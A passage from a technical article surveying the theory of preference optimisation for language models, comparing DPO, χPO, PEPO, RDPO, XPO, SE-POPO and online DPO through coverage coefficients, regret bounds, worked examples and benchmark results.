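$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \Big[\sqrt{\bar C(\tilde\pi)\,\varepsilon} + \beta\,\bar C(\tilde\pi)\Big] + \Big[\sqrt{\bar C(\hat\pi)\,\varepsilon} - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\bar C(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

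The first bracket accounts for underrating the comparison policy, and $\beta\,\bar C(\tilde\pi)$ is the bias that the penalty causes. The second bracket accounts for overrating the trained policy. As that policy moves further from what the data cover, its possible error grows as the square root of $\bar C(\hat\pi)$, but its penalty grows in proportion to $\bar C(\hat\pi)$. The penalty eventually outgrows the error, and the bracket never exceeds $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$. A KL penalty does not cancel the error in this way, so the coverage of the trained policy stays in the bound.

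What remains is a choice of $\beta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\bar C(\tilde\pi) = 4$, the bias is 0.02 and the overoptimisation term is 0.01 at $\beta = 0.005$. A tenfold increase in $\beta$ raises the bias to 0.2, while a tenfold decrease raises the overoptimisation term to 0.1. The best $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\bar C(\tilde\pi)}$, and it gives

$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\text{ of order }\; V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\bar C(\tilde\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

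where $V_{\max}$ is the largest difference in implicit reward that the policy class allows. This is regret in true reward, without any penalty.

### What the guarantee requires

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that responses are sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy class must contain the optimal policy for the mixed penalty, which differs from $\pi^*_\beta$. The implicit rewards must also be bounded, which developers can enforce by clipping.

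Bounding the implicit rewards caps every candidate policy's probability ratio at about $V_{\max}/\beta$, which provides a form of global coverage. Inserting that cap into an ordinary all-policy bound gives a guarantee, but with $\beta$ chosen to balance the two error terms, regret falls only as $n^{-1/3}$. The $n^{-1/2}$ rate needs the cancellation described above. A policy class for DPO can't have such a small cap if it contains $\pi^*_\beta$, whose ratios can approach $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$.

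Tuning $\beta$ is harder because the best value depends on the coverage of the comparison policy, which nobody knows in advance. If $\beta$ is set from the sample size alone, the guarantee holds for all comparison policies, but $\bar C$ replaces $\sqrt{\bar C}$ in the bound. For a policy with $\bar C = 100$, reaching the same regret then takes 100 times as many preference comparisons. When the candidates come from a class of bounded rewards, Huang and colleagues prove that a single $\beta$ achieves the $\sqrt{\bar C}$ rate against every comparison policy, but they note that it is unclear how to find this $\beta$ from data.

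Single-policy coverage can still be a demanding requirement for whole responses. The mild policy from the section on trajectories, which preferred one option 60% of the time in each of 200 choices, had an average ratio of about 2,550. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $V_{\max} = 2$ and a target regret of 0.1, the bound requires about 56 million comparisons, not counting the factor $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ and any constants.

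The Bradley-Terry assumption also matters more here than in the derivation of DPO. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is insufficient for any algorithm when preferences can be cyclic and the goal is a Nash equilibrium. They construct two problems in which the data cover an equilibrium policy with a coefficient of at most 2, yet every algorithm falls short by at least 1/8 on one of them, however many comparisons the data contain. This is because establishing that a policy is unbeaten requires comparing it with responses that may be missing from the data. An iterative version of χPO, in which the model plays against itself under a learned preference model, has a guarantee if the data cover a nearly best reply to each policy.

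### Two rare responses again

The example that defeated DPO shows what the new loss changes. The common response has a reward of 1/2, and nearly all the rest of the reference's output is a worthless response. The data contain neither rare response, and both methods fit the reward function that confuses the excellent one with the bad one. For $n = 10{,}000$, they turn it into these policies:

| $\beta$ | DPO: probability of the wrong rare response | DPO: regret against the common response | χPO: probability of the wrong rare response | χPO: regret against the common response |
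|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.011 | 0.03% | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.34 | 0.05% | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.24% | 0.0012 |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 2.5% | 0.012 |

Under the KL penalty, a reward advantage of 1/2 multiplies the odds of the wrong response by $\exp(1/(2\beta))$, which outweighs its rarity once $\beta$ is below $1/(2\log n)$, or 0.054 here. Below that threshold, DPO's regret stays above a positive constant however large $n$ is. Under χPO, the probability of the wrong response is about $1/(4\beta n)$ for small $\beta$, and setting $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$ makes the regret shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. χPO also makes the common response more likely than it was under the reference, whereas DPO makes it less likely.

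The first row favours DPO, because χPO's stronger penalty leaves it with more of the worthless response. In fact DPO does reasonably well in this example with the right $\beta$: at 0.109 its regret is 0.0098. For a separation that survives tuning, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which the common response is better than the others by only $\log 2/(2\log n)$. A $\beta$ large enough to be safe on the first prompt is too large to exploit this small difference on the second. Averaged over both prompts, and with the best $\beta$ for DPO, the regrets are:

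| $n$ | DPO, best $\beta$ | χPO, $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.0025 |
| 100 million | 0.0039 | 0.000006 |

DPO's regret falls no faster than $1/\log n$, so halving it can mean squaring the number of comparisons.

### Tests on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared the two losses on the TL;DR summaries with a Pythia model of one billion parameters and three random seeds. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline:

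| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the difference between χPO and DPO there is within the noise. A developer who already knows when to stop training and which $\beta$ to use would gain little from χPO. A bad choice harms performance far less with χPO than with DPO, although χPO still lost 8 points between the second and fourth pass at $\beta = 0.05$.

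At the same $\beta$, χPO regularises more strongly than DPO because it adds a penalty, and the model trained with χPO stayed much closer to the reference. The clip also helps keep the model close to the reference on long responses. At $\beta = 0.05$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, if the rejected response keeps its reference probability, a pair stops contributing to the gradient once the preferred response is about 37 times as likely as before. For a 200-token response, this happens when each token becomes 1.8% more likely.

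### Adding a supervised loss

A rival remedy keeps the DPO loss and adds ordinary supervised fine-tuning on good responses. Developers had used this combination before anyone had a theory of it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from a form of pessimism in which an adversary chooses the reward. For each policy, the adversary looks for a reward function that fits the comparisons but values that policy as little as possible, and the learner picks the policy that does best against this adversary:

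$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $\eta$ sets the adversary's strength, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline policy, needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

Solving this directly would be impractical, so Liu and colleagues swap the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the familiar one, with value $\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting it, and writing the reward as an implicit reward, leaves a single loss, up to a constant:

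$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second term is a supervised loss on the baseline's responses, which in practice are the preferred responses in the dataset. Suppose the data consist of one comparison, in which response A beat response B, and a third response C is worthless. Any policy that never gives B minimises the DPO loss, even one that gives C half the time. With the supervised term added, only the policy that always gives A minimises the combined loss.

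With $\eta$ and $\beta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, the regret in true reward is of order $C_{\mathcal R}^2/\sqrt n$, ignoring factors for the reward range, the size of the reward class and the comparison policy's KL divergence. The coefficient $C_{\mathcal R}$ measures the average reward error under the comparison policy relative to the root-mean-square error on the data. If the pairs and the baseline both come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then $C_{\mathcal R}^2$ is at most $\bar C(\tilde\pi)$, so the guarantee matches the one χPO has without tuning.

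The weak point is the swap, which is valid if the reward class is convex (the average of any two candidate rewards is also a candidate) or satisfies a slightly weaker condition. For implicit rewards, convexity would require a network that can represent any two policies to also represent their normalised geometric mean. Neural networks of a fixed size generally can't do this.

Huang and colleagues show that the difference matters, again using the example of the two rare responses. Before the swap, the learner can choose a policy that favours the common response, which does well under either candidate reward because that response is worth 1/2 under both. After the swap, the learner has to return the optimal policy for one of the two rewards. The supervised term doesn't favour either policy, because both give the common response the same probability. The method therefore fails as DPO does. It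 would not fail with a convex class, which would include the average of the two rewards, and under that average neither rare response looks exceptional.

This is a counterexample to the general guarantee, so the supervised loss may still help in practice. Liu and colleagues tested it on two models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the resulting models' responses to DPO's in 56% and 54% of 150 comparisons, with a sampling error of about 4 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. The preferred responses also kept a higher likelihood than under DPO, as expected from a loss that raises it directly.

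### Pessimism without knowing the source of the data

Both remedies use a known policy as a stand-in for the data. χPO measures uncertainty by a policy's distance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the supervised loss needs a baseline policy that the data cover. Like the KL penalty, χPO's penalty gives little protection when the responses came from models other than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as in UltraFeedback.

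Barla and colleagues estimate uncertainty from disagreement instead. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains one policy $\pi^\ell$ on each with a slightly altered DPO loss. Its output policy is

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell}\; \pi^\ell(y \mid x)\,e^{-\zeta^\ell(x)},$$

where $\zeta^\ell(x)$ puts the implicit rewards of the different policies on a common scale. A response gets a high probability only if every policy in the ensemble rates it highly. This is the optimal policy under $J_\beta$ for the lowest of the ensemble's implicit rewards.

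The altered loss makes each policy rely less on small samples. In the analysis, it lowers the estimated log-odds of a response to what they would be if the response had lost two more comparisons. The estimate falls from 1.10 to 0 for a response that won 3 of 4 comparisons, but only to 1.02 for one that won 75 of 100.

To estimate the gap between two responses, the proof takes the lowest rating of the first and subtracts the highest rating of the second. Barla and colleagues show that, with high probability, this estimate is no larger than the true gap on average over second responses from the data. The argument for pessimism then applies, and regret under $J_\beta$ is of order

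$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\bar C\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal Y|^2}{n}},\;\; \frac{C_\infty\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal Y|^2}{\beta n}\right\}$$

up to logarithmic factors. $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal Y|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses. The coefficients $\bar C$ and $C_\infty$ are the average and largest ratios of the comparison policy's probabilities to those of the true data source. Nobody has to know either coefficient or the source itself.

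The proof treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a table, with no generalisation between them. With 100 prompts and 100 responses to each, $|\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|^2$ is a million, and the bound gives no useful guarantee for ordinary text. The theorem requires 59 policies for the same small problem at 95% confidence. The experiments used two or three, and larger ensembles did worse on two of the models because each policy had fewer comparisons to learn from.

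Sampling from the output policy exactly means drawing a response from one ensemble member and accepting it with a probability that depends on the others' agreement. This can take many attempts when they disagree. A faster version combines the policies token by token, and Barla and colleagues used it in their main tests on UltraFeedback. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against the initial model, each at the method's best point in training:

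| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's win rate also levelled off during training, while DPO's fell. The other two methods lose their guarantees on this dataset, so the ranking fits the theory. But an ensemble can also improve answers by cancelling its members' noise, and the table does not show how much of PEPO's advantage comes from this rather than from pessimism.

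*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) sets the degree of caution by conformal calibration, which uses held-out data to choose ranges wide enough to contain the true value with a stated frequency. It applies these ranges to differences in reward and trains against them pessimistically. Its bound on regularised regret has separate terms for the limits of the policy class, the width of the ranges and the size of the unlabelled sample used for optimisation. A matching worst-case result shows that bias from the ranges can persist even as that sample grows.

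### Ratings of the gap

UltraFeedback also contains scores from GPT-4 for each response. Viano and colleagues use the difference between two scores, $\Delta_{\hat r}$, in two ways. Write $\Delta_\pi$ for the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. RDPO subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside that loss, so each pair contributes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\Delta_\pi - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta_{\hat r}\right),$$

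and the model must separate the responses further when the ratings are far apart. A smaller $\beta_1$ expresses more trust in the ratings. ML-RDPO instead adds a squared error, $(\Delta_{\hat r} - \beta\Delta_\pi)^2/(2v)$, to the DPO loss, where $v$ is the assumed variance of the ratings. It can use datasets in which only some pairs have ratings.

Ratings help most when one response is much better than the other. The bound for ML-RDPO contains the smaller of $e^{R_{\max}}R_{\max}^2$ and $R_{\max}^2 + v$, which are 181 and 10 when $R_{\max} = 3$ and $v = 1$. With the right $\beta_1$, the bound for RDPO depends on the smaller of the ratings' error and DPO's statistical error, so poor ratings need not make the guarantee worse.

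None of this reduces the coverage the data must provide, because a rating gives information only about the responses that someone rated. Viano and colleagues prove single-policy versions by adding a $\chi^2$ penalty and assuming that the data come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but they found that the penalty could make training numerically unstable. The penalty uses probability ratios without taking their logarithm, and these ratios can be extremely large for long responses.

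Without that penalty, they tested three models on two benchmarks and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the answers with GPT-4's. RDPO ranked first in three of the six tests and second or third in the others. When they swapped the scores within up to 30% of pairs, RDPO got worse quickly at $\beta_1 = 1/40$ but hardly changed at $\beta_1 = 1/10$.

### How the methods compare

The rates below leave out factors for the reward range and, except for PEPO, the size of the policy or reward class:

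| Method | Policies the data must cover | Regret after $n$ comparisons | Main extra assumption | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | every candidate | $\sqrt{\bar C_{\max}/n}$ under $J_\beta$ | bounded implicit rewards | none |
| χPO | the comparison policy | $\sqrt{\bar C/n}$ in true reward, or $\bar C/\sqrt n$ without tuning | responses come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | one changed line |
| DPO with supervised loss | the comparison policy | $\bar C/\sqrt n$ in true reward | convex reward class, covered baseline | one more loss term |
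| PEPO | the comparison policy | $\sqrt{\bar C\,\lvert\mathcal X\rvert\lvert\mathcal Y\rvert^2/n}$ under $J_\beta$ | a small table of prompts and responses | several policies, slower generation |
| RDPO and ML-RDPO | every candidate | as DPO, with smaller factors if ratings are good | informative ratings | collecting ratings |

χPO has the strongest theorem for general policy classes and costs almost nothing to try, provided that the developer generates the responses from the reference model. PEPO suits borrowed data better, but its output is a rule for combining several models, so it works best as the last stage of training. A self-play method from 2024 also needs only single-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues object that it relies on an unusual realisability assumption and about $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ rounds of training to reach a regret of $\varepsilon_0$, which is 10,000 rounds for a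 regret of 0.01.

No DPO-like method yet has a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the source of the responses is unknown. Both conditions apply to anyone who trains a network on a public preference dataset. Barla and colleagues regard the lack of such a guarantee as the most important open question from their work.

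## What changes when the model generates its own training data?

Pessimistic methods treat the dataset as fixed and steer the model away from responses that the dataset covers poorly. If annotators are still available during training, the developer can instead have the model write such responses and ask the annotators to judge them.

In each round of online DPO, the current model generates a pair of responses, which is labelled and added to the dataset. The next model is the policy with the lowest DPO loss on all the pairs so far. Iterative DPO is a close variant that collects a large batch from each model and updates the model only a few times. The reference policy in the loss stays the same throughout. HyPO, the method of Song and colleagues, also samples from the current model, but its samples are unlabelled, so they give no information about which responses are good.

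The new comparisons involve the trained model's own responses, and reward errors on those responses cause regret. This is consistent with experiments by Tang and colleagues, in which offline training made models good at picking the better response in a pair but worse at writing responses, and online training did the opposite.

### A good response that the model never tries

Collecting labels during training does not guarantee progress. Xie and colleagues prove this with an example that has one prompt and two responses, a common one with reward 1/2 and an excellent one with reward 1. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the excellent response with probability $p = \exp(-1/(8\beta))$, and the only candidate policies are $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi^*_\beta$. The reward difference multiplies the odds of the excellent response by $\exp(1/(2\beta))$, which far outweighs its rarity, so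 $\pi^*_\beta$ gives it almost every time.

Training starts at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the first round will probably compare the common response with itself. Such a pair adds $\log 2$ to the loss of every policy. The two candidates tie, the minimiser may be $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ again, and the next round starts from the same place. Each round has a chance of at most $2p$ of producing the excellent response. With a probability of about 37%, nothing changes for the first $\tfrac12\exp(1/(8\beta))$ rounds, and the regret under $J_\beta$ stays above 1/8 the whole time:

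| $\beta$ | Reference probability of the excellent response | Rounds without progress | Regret during those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 6 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 259 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 270,000 | 134,000 | 0.37 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion | 0.37 |

Developers often use $\beta = 0.1$, but the delay depends only on the ratio of the rewards to $\beta$. With rewards of 5 and 10, $\beta = 0.1$ gives the same delay as $\beta = 0.01$ in the table.

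Sampling from the current model cannot help, because that model lacks the excellent response. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, since new behaviour appears only if the model happens to produce it. Their proof assumes that the learner breaks ties in favour of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A learner that chose the other candidate would succeed at once, but the DPO loss does not favour that choice.

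### Optimism in one extra term

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which Xie and colleagues propose, adds such a reason. In each round, one response comes from the current model and the other, $\tilde y$, comes from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The next policy minimises

$$\sum_{i \le t} \ell_i(\pi) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i \le t} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. The term lowers the probability of responses that the reference gives.

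This is a form of optimism, which means acting on the most favourable view that the data allow. For the optimal policy, $r^* = \beta\log(\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. If a policy makes the reference's usual responses much less likely, and the rewards of those responses are known, then its implied $\beta\log Z(x)$ must be large. Such a policy would be optimal only if some other response were much better. The new term favours such policies among those that fit the comparisons about equally well. Either the better response exists and the model finds it, or annotators reject what the model tries and the DPO terms then penalise the policy.

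In the two-response example with $\beta = 0.01$, both candidates have a DPO loss of $\log 2$ after the first round. But the log-probability of the common response is about 0 under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and −37.5 under $\pi^*_\beta$, so XPO selects $\pi^*_\beta$ for any positive $\alpha$. The second round then almost certainly compares the excellent response with the common one, and 62% of annotators prefer the excellent one. If a label favouring the common response returns training to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the term XPO adds grows with each further round, and XPO eventually selects $\pi^*_\beta$ again.

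The analysis rests on another way of splitting regret. Let $e = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r^*$ be the error in a policy's implicit reward. For any policy $\pi$ and any other policy $\nu$,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}[e].$$

It holds because $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]$ is $-J_\beta(\pi)$ and the two averages over $\nu$ add up to $\beta\log Z(x)$, the value of the best policy. Xie and colleagues derive it from the Bellman-error identity and use $\nu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$.

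The earlier policy that overestimates the good response's reward by 1 has a regret of 0.123, which is the sum of −0.336 from the first average and 0.459 from the difference in error. The first average is negative because the policy is optimistic. Its implied value for the prompt is 1.28, while the true optimum is 0.84.

XPO's extra term pushes the first average down. Since $\pi^*_\beta$ would make that average zero, the policy that XPO selects cannot do much worse than $\pi^*_\beta$ on the whole objective. Its regret is therefore at most roughly its reward error on its own responses, compared with its error on the reference policy's responses. The offline proof also had to control the error on responses from $\pi^*_\beta$, which the data might lack. Optimism removes that requirement, just as pessimism removes the need to control the error on the trained policy's responses. Optimism suits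 online training because annotators will soon see what the current model writes.

### How often can the model be surprised?

The policy changes every round, so its next responses may again be unlike anything in the data. Coverability limits how often that can happen. It is the coverage coefficient that the best possible data distribution $\mu$ would give the whole policy class:

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \min_\mu \max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

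For a single prompt, this equals the sum over responses of the highest probability any candidate policy gives each one. It is just under 2 for the two-candidate example, where the largest ratio to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is about 270,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. If the candidates are all policies over three responses, it is 3. Nobody has to know $\mu$ or sample from it. The proof only uses the fact that once earlier policies have produced a response often enough relative to $\mu$, a policy that fits the data cannot be badly wrong about that response on average.

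With one comparison per round, the best of the policies from $T$ rounds has a regret under $J_\beta$ of order

$$(V_{\max} + R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}},$$

up to logarithmic factors in $T$. As before, $R_{\max}$ is the range of the true reward and $V_{\max}/\beta$ bounds every log-ratio. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, deterministic transitions and a class that contains $\pi^*_\beta$. Coverability refers to whole trajectories, which for text makes no difference. The bound has no factor of $\exp(1/\beta)$, so a developer can let $\beta$ shrink as $T$ grows and obtain a guarantee on true reward.

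The guarantee is weak for language models because $C_{\text{cov}}$ can be very large. If the class contains, for each of a million answers, a policy that always gives that answer, then $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at least a million. In some problems of this kind, no strategy does well. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) considers a hidden string of $H$ bits, with a reward of 1 for producing exactly that string and 0 otherwise. After $m$ attempts, any algorithm that samples from its current policy and sees only final rewards has an expected shortfall of at least $1 - (m+1)2^{-H}$. With 30 bits and a million attempts, that is 0.999. Coverability is $2^H$ for the class with one policy per string, so the theorem for XPO gives no useful guarantee here. Exploration helps when a wrong answer reveals something about the right one, or when there are few candidates.

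Difficulties remain even when $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small. At $R_{\max} = 5$, the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is 22,000, so achieving the same regret takes about 490 million times as many comparisons. The extra term also makes the objective non-convex, even for log-linear policies, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to get harder as $\beta$ falls, which is when exploration matters most. Finally, the theorem sets $\alpha$ using $C_{\text{cov}}$ and $R_{\max}$, which a developer would not know.

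### Finding an opponent of the right strength

XPO always compares the model's responses with responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the comparisons become lopsided as the model improves, which causes the exponential factor. Chen and colleagues remove this factor with SE-POPO, which replaces the policy used for comparison from time to time.

Suppose the reward of the model's current response is 3 below that of the best response. Against an opponent whose reward is 6 below the best, the current response wins 95.3% of comparisons and the best would win 99.8%, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. Against an opponent 4 below the best, the figures are 73.1% and 98.2%, a difference of 25 points. The paper's central lemma shows more generally that if the current response's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward relative to the best response is at most $20R_{\max}$ times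 its shortfall in win probability.

SE-POPO therefore explores to raise the win probability against the current opponent, which does not require knowing how large the reward differences are. Its bonus is the predicted win rate, whereas XPO's depends on the predicted value. After a fixed number of rounds, the resulting policy becomes the next opponent. Suppose the best response almost always beats the current opponent. A policy that nearly matches the best response's win rate must then win far more than half the time, so it is better than the opponent by at least a constant amount. After about $R_{\max}$ such stages, the opponent is close enough to the best response.

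Reaching a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ in true reward takes on the order of $d\,R_{\max}^7\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards. At $R_{\max} = 5$, the factor $R_{\max}^7$ is about 78,000. The theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, though an appendix extends it to more general classes. It also requires $\beta$ to shrink as the number of rounds grows.

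### Tests of exploration

Both groups ran three iterations of training from a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, drawing a large batch of pairs in each. These are the results after the third iteration, with the length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Xie and colleagues | Arena-Hard, Xie and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, Chen and colleagues | Held-out training prompts, Chen and colleagues |
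|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 27.3% | 24.9% | 36.1% | 72.4% |
| XPO | 29.4% | 27.2% | 38.2% | 73.0% |
| SE-POPO | – | – | 40.1% | 73.3% |

XPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by about 2 points in both sets of experiments. The agreement makes the lead more credible than either result alone would, but Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points. XPO also lost less accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Between the first and third iterations, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 72.9% with DPO and from 76.6% to 76.0% with XPO.

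The experiments depart from the theory. Xie and colleagues drew both responses from the current model, although they warn that this can prevent adequate exploration when $\beta$ is small, and they set $\alpha$ to zero in the third iteration. Chen and colleagues dropped the part of their bonus that requires fresh responses, because generating them was too slow. The remaining part, like XPO's term, mainly makes the second response less likely. They note that such a term encourages longer answers, and both exploratory methods produced answers about 4% longer than DPO's.

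Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent using iterative DPO without a bonus. After the second iteration, drawing both responses from the current model and drawing one from the initial model gave nearly the same win rate against the initial model (87.0% and 86.8%), but the first method gave a higher average reward (−3.35 against −4.09). They report that the reward distribution hardly changed in the third iteration when the initial model was the opponent, although their table lists the two average rewards for that iteration in the opposite order, apparently by mistake. So a fixed opponent protects exploration in the theory of XPO, but can slow learning once the model is much better than that opponent.

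### How one batch improves the next

Plain online DPO often beats offline DPO without any exploration bonus. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* attributes this to coverage improving during training. A large enough batch moves the policy closer to $\pi^*_\beta$. The policy's responses then cover $\pi^*_\beta$ better, so the next batch of the same size is more informative.

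The theorem concerns policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big),$$

where the $d$ features $\phi$ are known and have length at most 1, and $\theta$ has length at most $R$. Here $R$ limits how far a policy can move from the reference; it is not a reward range. Preferences follow Bradley-Terry, and $\pi^*_\beta$ belongs to the class, with parameters $\theta^*$. The features must also vary under $\pi^*_\beta$ in every direction, with a variance of at least $\lambda$.

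Coverage here compares variances rather than probabilities. Let $C(r)$ be the smallest number such that, for every policy whose parameters are within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$, the variance of any linear score under $\pi^*_\beta$ is at most $C(r)$ times its variance under that policy. For example, if $\pi^*_\beta$ gives two responses equally often and the reference policy gives one of them only once in 1,000 times, the variance under $\pi^*_\beta$ is about 250 times the variance under the reference. At the optimum, $C(0) = 1$, and $C(r)$ never exceeds $e^{2r}$. The theorem also requires the square root of $C$, or of some upper bound on it, to be a convex function of $r$. The bound $e^{2r}$ meets this condition.

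Suppose the current policy lies within $r_k$ of $\theta^*$. After DPO on $n$ fresh pairs from that policy, the next one lies, with high probability, within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k), \qquad A = \frac{52\,d\,e^{4\beta R}}{\lambda\beta^2}\,\log\frac{9\beta R n}{\delta},$$

provided that $r_{k+1}$ is at most $R$ and at most $1/(2\beta)$. With $R = 4$, $\beta = 0.1$, $C(r) = e^{2r}$ and a batch size for which $A/n = 0.0025$, the recursion gives:

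| Batches so far | Distance from $\theta^*$, at most | Coverage coefficient, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2,981 |
| 1 | 2.73 | 235 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.053 | 1.1 |

If all five batches came from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the same formula would give a distance of 1.22. With batches a quarter of the size, the argument would fail at the first step, which would give a distance of 5.46, worse than the starting point. The constants are far too large for practical use. With 10 features, $\lambda = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, each batch in this example would need about 30 billion comparisons.

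After $K$ batches, the squared distance is at most the larger of two terms, one that falls as $1/n$ and no longer contains the coverage coefficient, and one that shrinks exponentially with $K$. The squared distance is an upper bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$, the direction of KL divergence that determines regret, so a distance of $\varepsilon$ means a regret of at most $\beta\varepsilon^2$.

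For comparison, the paper proves a lower bound for every method that learns from pairs drawn only from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Write $C$ for $C(R)$, the coefficient at the start. When $\beta$ is of order $1/R$, which keeps rewards bounded, an offline method needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. Online DPO needs about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, whichever is larger. With $C = 10{,}000$ and $R = 5$, and ignoring constants and other factors, that gives:

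| Target distance $\varepsilon$ | Offline | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 250,000 |

Online learning has no advantage over offline learning at low precision. Poor coverage multiplies the amount of data offline learning needs to reach a given precision, while for online learning it adds a roughly fixed amount.

If coverage improves fast enough as the policy approaches the optimum, the middle batches can be much smaller, and the total is about the size of the first and last batches combined. A developer with a limited labelling budget would use most of it on the first batch, when coverage is poor, and the last, when precision matters.

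### What happens to the reference between rounds?

Some iterative methods replace $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the latest model after each round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* shows why this changes the objective. If every round is solved exactly, each one multiplies the policy by $\exp(r^*/\beta)$, so after $K$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(Kr^*/\beta)$. This is the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/K$. Ten exact rounds at $\beta = 1$ therefore give the same policy as one at $\beta = 0.1$, and with more rounds the policy collapses onto the highest-reward response. True reward keeps rising, but the regret under the original $J_\beta$ eventually rises too.

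The paper found a small effect of this kind with REBEL, a method that fits log-ratios to the differences between a reward model's scores and measures each update from the previous policy. REBEL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.8% after three iterations and fell to 42.9% after five. A version that subtracts part of the reward already learned reached 44.1% after five iterations and was still improving. Fitting score differences also avoids the randomness of preference labels, so in theory the error falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, until it reaches the reward model's error.

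### Online and offline DPO side by side

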